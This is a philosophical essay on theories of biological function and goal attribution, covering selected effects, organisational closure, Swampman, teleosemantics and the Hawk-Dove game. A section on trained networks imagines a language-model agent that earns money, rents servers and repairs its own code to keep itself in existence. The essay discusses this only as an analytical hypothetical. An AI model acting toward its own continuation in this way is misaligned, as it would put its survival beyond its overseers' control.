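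Cummins also argued against using selection to explain why a trait is present. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that collects and expels water. In fresh water, it keeps the cell from bursting. Some marine species have one too, although excess water is not a problem for them. Cummins concluded that whether a cell has a vacuole depends on the genes it inherits, not on what the vacuole does for it. He held that selection can remove organisms that carry a bad genetic plan but can't change the plan itself.

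He was right that a part's usefulness does not cause the mutation that produces it. But a biologist who asks why these organisms have vacuoles usually wants to know why vacuoles are common among them, and selection is a good answer to that. Selection can also affect which new plans arise. When it makes one useful mutation common, a later mutation that works only in combination with the first is much more likely to occur in an organism that already has the first. An organ as complicated as the heart probably arose through many such steps.

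### Contributions to an organism's goals

Like Cummins, Dong and Piccinini want to attribute functions by what parts do now, but they also want to keep a standard that parts can fail to meet. They define a function as a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to the goals of organisms. They recognise four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Neurons both transmit signals and give off heat, and either effect could figure in some causal analysis. But Dong and Piccinini regard the heat as incidental because, unlike the signals, it doesn't help the animal pursue its goals.

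The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. In their example, a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys the office. The headache saves that person's life, but headaches don't regularly save people from bombs, so this is not their function. A trait must also make its contribution at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, and it malfunctions when it doesn't. Aortic valves regularly help people to survive by shutting after each beat. The patient's valve doesn't shut when it should, so it is malfunctioning. Digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

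Earlier versions of this theory relied on statistics. In Christopher Boorse's version, which Tugby discusses, a part's normal function is its typical contribution to survival and reproduction among members of the species of the same sex and age group. Neander objected that if most people came to wear glasses, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose. Boorse accepted this, and compared it with sea turtles digging nests with their flippers. Selection may not have shaped the flippers for digging, but it seems natural to say that digging is now one of their functions.

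A standard based on what is typical may fail when malfunction becomes widespread. If an epidemic stiffened nearly everyone's valves, shutting would no longer be typical or regularly contribute to survival, yet it would be odd to conclude that the stiff valves were not malfunctioning. The standard could include the valves people had before the epidemic, but then the past would again help to set it, even if selection did not. Another question is why survival and reproduction count as goals. Dong and Piccinini say that populations have to pursue them to continue existing. The related organisational account treats functions as contributions to the upkeep of a system that maintains itself, and tries to base the goal on this self-maintenance.

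The main attraction of the goal-contribution account is how it handles new traits. Suppose a mutation allows a bacterium to digest a sugar its ancestors could not use. This helps the bacterium at once, and Dong and Piccinini think it obvious that the trait has a function. On the selected-effects theory, the trait has no function until selection has favoured it. Piccinini makes a similar point about skin grafts in *Function Drives Structural Development*. After surgery, cells in the graft and the surrounding tissue release chemical signals, the small blood vessels on each side join up, and new ones grow until blood circulates through the graft. The cells' abilities presumably did not evolve for skin grafts, but Piccinini thinks they are still performing their function.

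A defender of selected effects could agree. Animals have always had wounds, and selection may have favoured these abilities because they restored the blood supply to damaged tissue, which is what they do in a graft. Whether the graft is a new situation depends on how one describes the effect that selection favoured, and one can often describe it in more than one way.

### Flies, food or small dark things?

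Some cells in a frog's visual system respond strongly to small dark moving things, and when they respond, the frog snaps. For the frog's ancestors, most such things were flies or other edible insects, so snapping at them was a good way to get food. But a frog will also snap at a small dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. The cells have worked perfectly if their function is to detect small dark moving things, but they have made a mistake if it is to detect flies, or food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine which of these is the function, because all three went together in the frog's evolutionary past.

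Asking what made a difference to the ancestors' success may narrow the choice. Their detectors responded to small, dark, moving things, and their bodies benefited from the nutrients. It did not matter that the prey was a fly, because a beetle of the same size, colour and food value would have set off the detector and fed the frog equally well. "Flies" therefore looks like the weakest of the three descriptions, which leaves a choice between what sets off the detector and what makes responding worthwhile.

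Neander chose small dark moving things. Responding to them is how the detector helps the frog get food and so survive. The tongue and the gut also help the frog get food, so in her view biologists should describe the detector's function by its own most immediate contribution. Millikan chose food, because the mechanisms that act on the detector's signal helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Neander's answer is more useful for finding out which part of a starving frog is damaged, while Millikan's is more useful for explaining why frogs have such a detector. Neither answer seems to follow from evolutionary history alone.

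*Internal perspectivalism* (Winning, 2020) describes a case that Neander's rule doesn't resolve. Over many generations, a population of mice has evolved hearing that is especially sensitive to one band of frequencies, because the hawks that hunt them make a noise in that band. The mice gain almost nothing from hearing anything else. Then a mutation makes some of the hawks nearly silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Winning argues that the mouse's hearing has malfunctioned if its function is to detect hawks or predators, but not if its function is to detect sounds, or predators that are noisy in that band. Neander's rule tells us to choose the most immediate step by which a trait helps an animal survive, but it doesn't help here because these descriptions differ only in how general they are.

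The example is less damaging than it looks, because a trait can fail to perform its function without malfunctioning. Even healthy lungs can't supply enough oxygen at the top of a very high mountain. Likewise, the mouse's ears work just as its ancestors' ears did, but the hawks have changed. Millikan's theory allows for this, since she distinguishes the conditions under which a thing normally performs its function from other conditions. We can therefore say that the mouse's ears are for detecting hawks and that they failed to detect this one, without calling them defective.

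This still doesn't settle which description is correct, and perhaps several are. The patient's valve has the function of shutting, of stopping backflow and of keeping the blood moving, and it does all three badly. For many purposes in biology, it doesn't matter which one we mention. It matters more to philosophers who want functions to determine what a brain state represents, because "there is a fly" and "there is something small and dark" are true in different circumstances. The rival theories have the same difficulty. The frog's detector regularly contributes to the frog's survival both by finding small dark things and by finding food, and the goal-contribution account gives no reason to prefer either description.

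### A heart with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces an atom-for-atom copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson did, and his heart pumps blood. But he has no ancestors and nobody designed him, so on the selected-effects theory his heart has no function. If the accident had copied the patient with the stiffened valve, the copy's valve would leak in the same way, but on this theory it would not be malfunctioning.

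Millikan accepts this result. She compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what "gold" means. In the real world, anything as intricate as a heart has the right kind of history, so its present features are a reliable sign that it has a function. Similarly, litmus paper turning red is a reliable sign of acid, but being acidic is not the same as turning litmus red.

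Her comparison would be more convincing if a valve's ancestry explained how the valve behaves now, as gold's atomic structure explains how gold behaves. Ancestry explains how the valve came to exist, but the patient's valve and the copy's valve leak for the same physical reason, and the same operation would help both people. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts that selected functions lack the relevant causal power, but argues that they can still help physiologists explain how complex systems operate.

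It is also unclear how much history a function needs. On Millikan's rough definition, the heart of Swampman's first child could already have a function. The child's heart would be a copy of a heart that pumped, and would exist partly because that heart kept Swampman alive long enough to have a child. On Neander's definition, functions would appear only once natural selection had acted on Swampman's descendants.

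Swampman is imaginary, and a theory of function can be useful in biology even if it has strange implications for him. The bacterium with the new mutation is a harder case, because such bacteria exist. A defender of selected effects can say that the new trait is useful but doesn't yet have a function, much as Williams refused to call every useful effect a function. This answer is a little awkward, but it applies only briefly, since selection can favour a useful trait within a few generations. The turtles are an easier case. Those that dig poor nests probably leave fewer young, so recent selection may well have favoured flippers that dig, whatever flippers first evolved to do.

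### Can a theory do without history?

Those who reject these verdicts can try to define functions by what things would do now. Bence Nanay holds that a heart has the function of pumping if pumping would contribute to the organism's fitness, so even a heart that can't pump can have this function. Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing gets its function from a system that regulates it by correcting it whenever it departs from some state. Both philosophers have used their theories to explain mental representation. For example, a state of a toad's brain might represent prey because it has the function of carrying information about prey.

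Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that theories of this kind face a dilemma. They rely on dispositions, which are facts about what a thing would do in certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but we still call it soluble because we have in mind what it would do in standard conditions. Nanay and Schroeder have to decide whether their dispositions depend on the animal's actual body and surroundings or on standard ones.

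If the actual circumstances count, mental states lose their content too easily. On Schroeder's theory, a visual state represents something only if the visual system would correct the state when it was wrong. A blindfold or a severed optic nerve prevents such correction, but people in these conditions can still have visual images and hallucinations. On Nanay's theory, if injury or captivity meant that nothing an animal did could improve its fitness, the states that guide its actions would represent nothing, even though the animal still acts.

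If standard conditions count instead, something has to determine which conditions are standard. A visual system corrects its errors only when it is properly connected to working eyes, the light is suitable and the body is free of disease. Hundertmark thinks that we identify these conditions as the ones in which everything works as designed, and that design in organisms is most plausibly a matter of past selection. These theories left out that history, but they would then need it to determine which conditions are standard.

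The argument is about mental content, and Hundertmark leaves open whether the two theories succeed as theories of function. But Nanay's theory seems to face a similar choice about the valve. Suppose the patient is also about to die of an unrelated disease, with no chance of having children or helping relatives. If we consider the valve in the patient's actual body, shutting would no longer contribute to the patient's fitness. The valve would then have no function, so it could no longer malfunction. If we instead imagine the valve in a normal body, we have to say what makes a body normal.

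Boorse would answer that question without appealing to evolutionary history, by saying that a normal body is one that is typical of its species. This doesn't obviously help with Swampman, who belongs to no species unless resembling human beings is enough to make him one. Hundertmark considers theories based on types, including Piccinini's, the most promising way out of the dilemma, but doubts that they can handle cases like Swampman or explain how to sort traits into types. The dilemma is therefore most serious for people who gave up history because of Swampman, and less serious for Dong and Piccinini, who are more concerned with new mutations. Even they may have trouble if the first bacterium's new enzyme breaks down, because there are no others of its type to set a standard, except perhaps the same enzyme earlier.

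### Is there room for more than one theory?

In *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes the twenty years after Wright's article as a period of convergence, with much of the work refining Wright's idea. Many philosophers now think that biologists use more than one concept of function. Justin Garson distinguishes the question of why a part is there, which selected effects help to answer, from the question of what it does in the system that contains it, which causal roles help to answer. Millikan makes room for both by distinguishing a thing's function from what it functions as. For example, clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle but have no purpose. The goal-contribution account is most useful for asking whether a part benefits its owner, especially when the part is new or the body is repairing itself.

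This division of labour is a little less neat than it sounds. Neander (2017) argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a notion of normal function, and that Cummins's original notion is not the one they need. For example, a textbook account of the circulation describes valves that shut, even though some people's valves leak. It explains how the system works when nothing is wrong with it, so it already assumes some standard of what is normal.

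Selected effects may not fully answer the other question either. Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that evolution is often too complicated for a single favoured effect to explain why a trait is there. A colour pattern, for instance, may help animals while it is rare and harm them once it becomes common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if populations usually settle into a stable balance. Garson replied that a partial or recent contribution to fitness can still explain a trait well. That seems right for the valve, since animals with badly leaking valves have probably always been at a disadvantage.

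Pluralism works as long as the theories address different questions. A palaeontologist who analyses a fossil jaw doesn't disagree with a biologist who studies why such jaws evolved. Pluralism about malfunction is harder, because the theories can give different answers to the same question. The selected-effects theory and the goal-contribution account both imply that the patient's valve is malfunctioning, but they may differ about an exact copy of it. On Cummins's theory, neither valve is malfunctioning. A pluralist can say that the copy fails to meet one standard and that the other standard doesn't apply to it. This is consistent, but it gives "malfunction" more than one meaning, so people who disagree about a case have to say which one they are using. Doctors rarely need to do this, because the effects that selection favoured in human organs are mostly the ones that still help people stay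 alive.

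## Must a thing maintain itself to have purposes of its own?

Swampman's heart has no history, but its pumping would keep him alive, and his body would supply the heart with oxygen. On the organisational account, this is enough to give the heart a function, because it helps sustain a system that maintains itself. The account also keeps Wright's idea that a function explains why something is there. A heart that stops pumping soon decays with the rest of the body, so each heart is still there partly because of its own pumping, whatever earlier hearts did.

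### How a body produces its own conditions

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use a candle flame as a simple example of self-maintenance. The flame's heat vaporises wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off the waste gases. The burning in turn produces the heat. Mossio and colleagues call this circular dependence organisational closure. A rock doesn't have it, because the forces between its atoms hold it together without the rock having to do anything.

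A flame has closure, but its parts have no functions, because its many different chemicals all contribute to the same burning. The parts of a living cell do different jobs. The membrane keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside. The DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly, so the cell has to keep replacing them. Some of these proteins help build the membrane, and others copy the DNA.

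On this account, a type of part has a function if it meets three conditions:

- It contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
- The system produces several distinct parts, which contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the cells and removes their waste. The body built the heart and keeps it alive, partly by sending some of that blood through the heart's own muscle. The body also makes lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different jobs. Blood meets the conditions too. Red blood cells carry oxygen to every tissue, including the bone marrow, which makes new red cells to replace the old ones, which last about four months.

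Oxygen helps maintain the body, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional. The same reasoning has an odd result if surgeons give the patient with the leaking valve a metal replacement. The new valve would do what a healthy valve does, but the patient's body didn't produce it, so it would be useful without having a function, unless the relevant system is a larger one that includes the surgeons.

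Mossio and colleagues do allow for larger systems, and suggest that the heart's sound might have a secondary function where doctors use it for diagnosis, since the sound then helps keep the heart going. Pumping is still the heart's primary function, because it sustains the heart even in the simplest way of life the body could have.

### Where the norms come from

According to Mossio and colleagues, a self-maintaining system exists only as long as its activity meets certain conditions, and those conditions are the norms for that activity, without a designer having to impose them. The heart, for example, must pump because otherwise the body will die, and the heart with it.

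One might object that a candle flame must also keep its wax hot or go out, yet it does nothing wrong when a draught puts it out. Mossio and colleagues accept that flames have norms in their sense. This is less strange if norms are only facts about what a system has to do to continue. Barandiaran similarly treats norms as conditions that must already have been met for there to be an organism to describe, not as extra causes inside it. Like selected effects, norms of this kind don't give anyone a reason to act.

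The account would have a more serious problem if it gave functions to the parts of things like flames. Later versions try to prevent this by requiring closure among constraints. A constraint is something that guides a process without being used up in it, such as an enzyme that speeds up a reaction. Each constraint must depend on another and help sustain at least one more. Garson objects that many simple systems that hardly anyone would call alive meet even this requirement. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* responds by treating closure as a model meant to be very general. That may make closure more useful to scientists, but it doesn't help philosophers who want to use it to identify the things whose parts have functions.

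### Alive, but with something wrong

If the norm is to maintain the system, a part of a living body seems to be meeting it. A patient with a leaking valve is still alive, so it is unclear in what sense the valve is failing. Mossio and colleagues originally answered that the valve belongs to a class of systems in which such valves help maintain the system, and this one doesn't. That sounds right, but it makes the standard for one person's valve depend partly on how other people's valves work.

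Saborido, Moreno and Mossio later proposed a two-level account of malfunction. The first level consists of the processes that keep the body going, such as circulation and digestion, and the second consists of the nerves and hormones that regulate them. A part malfunctions if it works with the others in the body's present state but fails to adjust when a regulator shifts the body into a different state. Suppose a resting person has to run from danger. The nervous system speeds up the heart, but a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle, can't widen enough to carry the extra blood. The artery has a function because it carried enough blood to keep the person alive at rest, and it malfunctions because it can't meet the new demand.

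Barandiaran objects that this definition leaves out ordinary cases. An artery may be so narrow that it slowly damages the heart even at rest, but it doesn't count as malfunctioning, because no regulator has signaled for a change. The same is true of the leaking valve as long as the patient sits still. The highest regulator can't malfunction either. If the nervous system fails to respond to danger, it hasn't failed to respond to a signal from a higher regulator, because there isn't one. Barandiaran adds that most regulation is a matter of degree. The heart speeds up and slows down all day, and rarely switches between rest and alarm.

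His alternative starts from viability, the range of states from which a system can keep going. He illustrates it with a model of a cell that has a food supply, F, and a store of the chemicals it runs on, A. If F stays below about 4, in the model's units, A falls to zero and the cell dies. If F stays at 7, a large enough store settles at a steady level and the cell lives, but a cell with a very small store still dies. The cell is in the viable region if it would survive with its present food supply. It is in the precarious region if it is alive but will die unless the supply rises in time. It is in the terminal region if no increase can save it.

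At each point in the precarious region, the food supply has to rise at some minimum rate for the cell to survive. Barandiaran calls the set of these minimum rates the normative field. Suppose the supply at some point has to rise by at least 2 units an hour. If the cell swims towards food and raises the supply by 3, its swimming is functioning properly. If swimming raises the supply by only 1, it is "subfunctional", since it works in the right direction but too slowly. If it takes the cell away from food, it is malfunctioning, and if the cell doesn't swim at all, the mechanism is nonfunctional.

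On this account, a part can fail while the body still copes. When one kidney is damaged, the other filters more blood and may do the whole job for years, but the extra work gradually scars it. This scarring shows that the body depended on having two kidneys. Similarly, a heart can make up for a leaking valve by pushing out more blood with each beat, but the strain will eventually weaken it. For most medical cases, this account works better than the two-level one.

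Identifying which part is at fault is harder. A cell may be starving because its membrane lets in too little food or because the cell swims too slowly. Barandiaran suggests varying each part's activity, within the limits of what it could realistically do, to see which change would save the cell. But a valve stiffened by disease can't realistically shut. If we set the limits by the valve's current condition, it is already doing all it can. If we set them by a healthy valve, we need to know what makes a valve healthy. Hundertmark raised much the same difficulty for other theories that don't rely on history.

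### Is selection only a filter?

The organisational account would be helped if selection could not be a source of purpose at all. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) argue that selection history alone is not enough. Natural selection, they say, does no physical work. Animals do the work of growing, keeping warm, finding food and producing more young than will survive, and selection acts like a sieve on the results. A trait must therefore already do something for organisms before selection can favour it, so selection presupposes function and doesn't create it. For example, the simple eyes that came before modern ones helped animals to see, even though better eyes later replaced them.

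García-Valdecasas and Deacon also see a vicious regress in the selected-effects account. If each heart has its function because of earlier hearts, we never reach a heart whose function has been explained. But selected-effects theorists can stop the regress, because their definition refers to what earlier hearts did, not what they were for. The first simple heart could have moved fluid around the body, and so helped the animal, without yet having the function of doing so.

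The point about benefit is stronger. Moving fluid benefited the animal before selection had acted on it, so selection can't be what makes an effect beneficial. But selection could still turn a beneficial effect into a function, which is roughly what Williams thought. They also object that the heart's red colour is inherited, so the theory implies that the colour is functional. As they acknowledge, this works only against versions of the theory that treat everything inherited alike, not against those that define a trait's function as the effect it was selected *for*.

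Their own proposal defines functions by the work an organism does at each moment against its tendency to run down. They compare this to the speed of a moving object, which has a definite value at an instant even though speed is distance divided by time. If a resting person loses heat at 100 watts, the body has to produce 100 watts to stay at the same temperature. This contribution has a direction, against cooling, and a size, and neither depends on the past. But a tumour also does a lot of work to keep itself going. To exclude it, we have to specify that the relevant system is the whole body and not the tumour, which closure was supposed to determine.

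### Sperm and the larger system

Sperm do nothing to keep a male animal alive, so they seem to fail the first of the three conditions. The call that greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon raises the same problem, since it helps the goslings and not the parent. A theory of function shouldn't imply that sperm have none. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, therefore apply the account to a larger "encompassing system" of parent and offspring. The offspring have the same kind of organisation as the parent, so reproduction is one way that organisation maintains itself beyond the life of any individual.

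Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, reply that this larger system is just a lineage. A donkey produces semen today because the semen of earlier donkeys helped produce that donkey. This explains the semen by what its predecessors did, as etiological theories have always done. Hearts have helped continue the lineage too, so there is no obvious reason to treat them differently. If a heart's function also depends on earlier hearts, the organisational account loses its main advantage of basing functions on what a part does now. Artiga and Martínez add that if a part must help maintain itself, the semen of many generations has to count as one scattered object, which they find "outlandish".

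Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, agree that their account is etiological in Wright's broad sense, because it explains why a part is there by what the part does. But they deny that the explanation has to refer to the past. The heart maintains the lungs, and the lungs maintain the heart a moment later. Strictly, this is a chain of events, and we get a circle by treating the earlier and later heart as the same and ignoring when each event happens. Mossio and Saborido do the same with parents and offspring. Observing the pattern takes time, but a part doesn't have to acquire its function over time, and even something that happened only once could have one.

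The complaint about scattered objects looks weaker when we consider blood cells. The oxygen a red cell brings to the marrow helps make later red cells, not the cell that carried it. If it is absurd to group such cells together, the account already has this problem inside a single body. A man who never has children is a harder case. His sperm don't maintain anything, so if they have a function, it must be because similar cells in other people help produce children. This explanation doesn't require selection, so it is too strong to say that the account simply becomes the selected-effects theory. But as in that theory, the function doesn't depend on what the man's own cells do.

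### A parasite in a mouse

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats. When it infects a mouse, it can make the mouse less wary of cats. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, argues that this change in behaviour plainly has the function of spreading the parasite, but that the organisational account can't explain why. The change doesn't help the mouse survive, and it doesn't maintain the pair of mouse and parasite, since the cat eats the mouse. The selected-effects theory can explain the function, because selection favoured parasites that changed mice in this way.

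A defender of the organisational account could apply it to the parasite's whole life cycle. Infected cats shed the parasite in their droppings, mice pick it up, and cats eat the mice. The parasite makes the mouse less cautious, which helps to produce more parasites. The change therefore has a function in the parasite's cycle, although for the mouse it is a failure of normal caution. Capraru says the account would need ad hoc changes to reach this conclusion, but Saborido and colleagues took the same step for sperm. Mossio and Saborido also say the account might apply to social and ecological systems.

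The difficulty is deciding where a self-maintaining system ends. Mice feed cats, and cats carry parasites that make mice easier to catch. If we count all three as one system, feeding cats may be a function of mice. Some ecologists might accept that, but feeding cats is hardly the mouse's own purpose.

### What this means for trained networks

If only self-maintaining things have purposes of their own, today's trained networks seem to have none. A network's parameters are numbers in a file, which, like a rock, lasts whether or not anyone uses it. A network switched off for a year will give the same answers as before, whereas a heart that has stopped for a few hours in a warm body is beyond repair. The network neither makes nor repairs the chips it runs on, and technicians replace them when they wear out. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the general point that conventional machines still depend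 mostly on something outside them for repair, goals and the interpretation of symbols.

Living things also depend on things they did not make, so such dependence alone does not distinguish a network from them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which asks whether language models could be alive, considers the objection that they rely on machines and code from elsewhere. Animals likewise rely on oxygen, and a tapeworm relies on its host to digest its food. The relevant difference is that the tapeworm grows its own hooks and skin, which would decay if it stopped feeding, whereas a present network has nothing comparable.

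The best reply is that this is true of how people now build and run networks, but isn't part of what a network is. *OpenLife* (2026), on autonomous agents built from language models, follows a tradition that defines life by self-producing organisation rather than by material. It counts an agent as having lifelike autonomy if its actions contribute to its own continued existence. Suppose a language model runs in a program that lets it earn money, rent servers, keep its own records and repair its own code, and that the whole system will be erased if the payments stop. Its existence would then depend on what it did, and its parts would contribute to that existence in different ways. It would rely on chips it didn't make, as a hermit crab relies on a shell it didn't make.

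*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further than most critics and rules this out, arguing that no purely computational process can have norms of its own because what counts as a computation depends on an observer. An observer may be needed to decide which sum a pattern of voltages stands for, but not to make it true that the server still has power or that the program's activity helped to pay for it. The argument shows at most that computation alone is not enough, and the imagined agent would also be a physical process.

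Giving a program something like a metabolism is also not enough. *Teleodynamic Learning* (ter Horst and Zambrano, 2026) describes a program that needs "energy" to become more complex. It sorts examples using hypotheses, which gain energy when they predict correctly. Adding a hypothesis uses energy, and the program removes those that do badly. According to ter Horst and Zambrano, the hypotheses themselves are the beneficiaries of the learning. A hypothesis does last only if it performs well enough, but the energy is a number in the program, and the hypotheses do nothing to maintain the program that keeps count of it. If a programmer deleted the removal step, bad hypotheses would last as long as good ones.

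One could instead treat the network as part of a larger system that maintains itself. A company's customers pay for the network's answers, and the company spends some of the money repairing its servers. The network then contributes to an organisation that keeps it running, much as the sound of the heart does when doctors use it to diagnose disease. Barandiaran mentions, but doesn't develop, the possibility that artefacts have functions of this kind within a wider social and technical way of life. But the network would then be something like an organ of the company, and could have a function, as a heart does, without having purposes of its own. Whether training gives it functions in some other way is a separate question.

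The argument also depends on its first premise, that only self-maintaining things have purposes of their own. People on hunger strike have a purpose that damages their bodies, and it is as much their own as any purpose could be. So a purpose can't be one's own because it contributes to one's upkeep. At most, a thing may have to maintain itself before it can have any purposes at all. This is supported by the fact that everything that clearly has purposes of its own is alive and maintains itself. But all those things are also products of natural selection, so we can't tell from these examples alone which of these features a network would need.

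## Is it right to describe organisms as if they pursued goals?

Worker honeybees sometimes lay eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers usually eat the eggs. A biologist might say that the workers want the hive to raise the queen's sons instead. This is a good evolutionary explanation. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters, and a worker is about twice as closely related to the queen's sons as to a half-sister's. Genes that lead workers to eat one another's eggs can therefore spread. But a worker's nervous system is probably too simple for her to want the hive to raise the queen's sons.

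Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers three views of statements like this. They may describe objective facts. They may come from an anthropomorphic bias, a habit of seeing human minds where there are none, in which case scientists should give them up. Or they may be useful in research even though they are not literally true. Okasha thinks the right view depends on the context, and he examines three contexts: the old debate about what makes a process goal-directed, experiments on whether animals have goals in mind, and evolutionary explanations like the one about the bees.

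### Goals in behaviour and goals in the head

Mayr, the cyberneticians and their critics mostly assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, sharing something important that science could discover. Okasha doubts this. The supposed kind includes embryos growing, wounds healing, salmon migrating and people writing articles. Someone who understands how a tadpole becomes a frog has learnt nothing about how a salmon finds the stream where it hatched. Perhaps these processes are alike only in reminding people of someone trying to do something.

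He thinks the best candidate for a real common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. This would explain how a salmon can be looking for a stream that has dried up, or a person for a pin that isn't there. Salmon do seem to remember the smell of their home stream, but it is much less clear that a tadpole's genes represent a frog. If this is what goal-directedness is, some of the standard examples may not have it.

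The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two experimental tests for whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes that food unattractive by pairing it with illness. If the rat then presses less, its action depends on how much it currently wants the food, but if it keeps pressing as before, it is acting out of habit. The second test is whether the rat can learn that a different action now produces the food. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without understanding what causes what.

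Other animals only look as though they plan. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and will take long detours to reach them, even when this means losing sight of the prey. They seem to study the route before setting off, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about which way to move, based on the horizontal lines they can see. Saying that the spider has worked out a route would be anthropomorphic and would discourage anyone from looking for the rule.

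### The organism as agent and selection as agent

When biologists say what a honeybee wants in eating eggs, they are usually describing the evolutionary function of egg-eating, not her brain. Okasha argues that talk of goals adds something to talk of functions, because a goal belongs to the whole organism rather than to a single trait. Treating an organism as an agent assumes that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. This assumption, which he calls "unity of purpose", is substantial and could be false.

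Describing organisms as if they pursued goals is partly wrong for some fruit flies. Some *Drosophila pseudoobscura* males carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt the production of sperm carrying a Y. These males make far fewer working sperm, which is bad for the fly, but all the surviving sperm carry that X chromosome. Biologists can't explain this by what the fly gains. Such conflicts between genes and the organism are limited because organisms have evolved many ways of suppressing them. Okasha concludes that describing organisms as agents is a useful heuristic that reflects a real fact about most of them.

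In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting aims too, and we still treat them as agents. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, and Wilson suggests we could simply say that the plant tolerates this. But that description leaves out the explanation for the sterility, which is that mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds and not pollen, so stopping pollen production doesn't reduce the transmission of their genes.

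In his book, Okasha also distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chose the best design. He thinks the first is often justified, but the second is usually misleading because it suggests that selection aims at ever better organisms. In the fruit flies, for example, an X chromosome that eliminates sons could in principle spread until a population had too few males to survive, an outcome that no agent trying to improve the flies would choose. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended treating selection as an agent.

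### Reasons that nobody has in mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is more comfortable with describing things as if they pursued goals. He says we take the "intentional stance" when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For example, someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

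Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the program, or an animal, *really* has beliefs and desires beyond the success of such predictions. He may be right that no sharp line separates real desires from as-if ones. But as Okasha points out, a distinction with borderline cases can also have clear ones, and the spider's planning seems to be a clear case of as-if planning.

Dennett also holds that a behaviour can have a reason that nobody has ever thought of. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it then won't have to share the food its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't know this, and neither did anybody else until people studied cuckoos. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". Selection favoured chicks that avoided sharing in this way, so the reason helps explain the behaviour even though nobody had it in mind.

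This seems largely to restate the selected-effects account in grander language, since the rationale is just the benefit for which selection favoured the behaviour. The language may still help by prompting biologists to ask what would make an odd behaviour sensible. But rationales are easy to invent. Cowbirds also lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and their chicks usually don't get rid of the host's young, although the argument about sharing food suggests they should. In experiments published in 2004, cowbird chicks grew faster with some of the host's young beside them. The foster parents brought more food to the fuller nest, and the cowbird took more than its share.

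### Does selection produce maximisers?

Treating organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness would be easier to justify if selection reliably made them maximise it. The geneticist Sewall Wright's "adaptive landscape", introduced in 1932, makes it seem natural that selection would. In one version, each point on a map stands for a possible genetic make-up of a population, and the height there is the population's average fitness. If every genotype has a fixed fitness, in simple models selection moves the population uphill, rather as gradient descent lowers a network's loss. The population stops at the first peak it reaches, which may be a low one, because getting to a higher peak would mean going down first. Wright thought chance changes in small populations might sometimes carry them across the valley to a higher peak.

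Two years earlier, Ronald Fisher had published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under the theorem, as Gardner (2017) presents it in *The purpose of adaptation*, the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, so the more individuals differ in fitness for heritable reasons, the faster selection raises the average. Because a variance is never negative, selection never directly lowers the average. Many biologists took this to mean that average fitness always goes up. Population geneticists later showed that it can go down, and *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* gives two of the reasons. Sexual reproduction can break up good combinations of genes, and a type's fitness can depend on how common it is.

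The Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, is a simple example of the second. Two animals meet over a prize that is worth 2 units of fitness. Doves display but never fight, so two doves get 1 each on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks fight until one is injured, which costs the loser 4. Each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so the average is −1. (These payoffs are added to some basic level of fitness, so a negative payoff doesn't mean a negative number of offspring.)

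Suppose a fraction p of the population are hawks, and animals meet at random. The average payoffs are:

- for a hawk, 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p
- for a dove, 1 − p
- for the whole population, p(2 − 3p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p²

In a population of nearly all doves, a hawk gets a payoff of almost 2 and a dove about 1, so hawks spread until they make up half the population. At that point hawks and doves both get 0.5, and the average payoff has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.5. The animals would all be better off if they were all doves, but selection takes the population away from that state because a rare hawk does better still.

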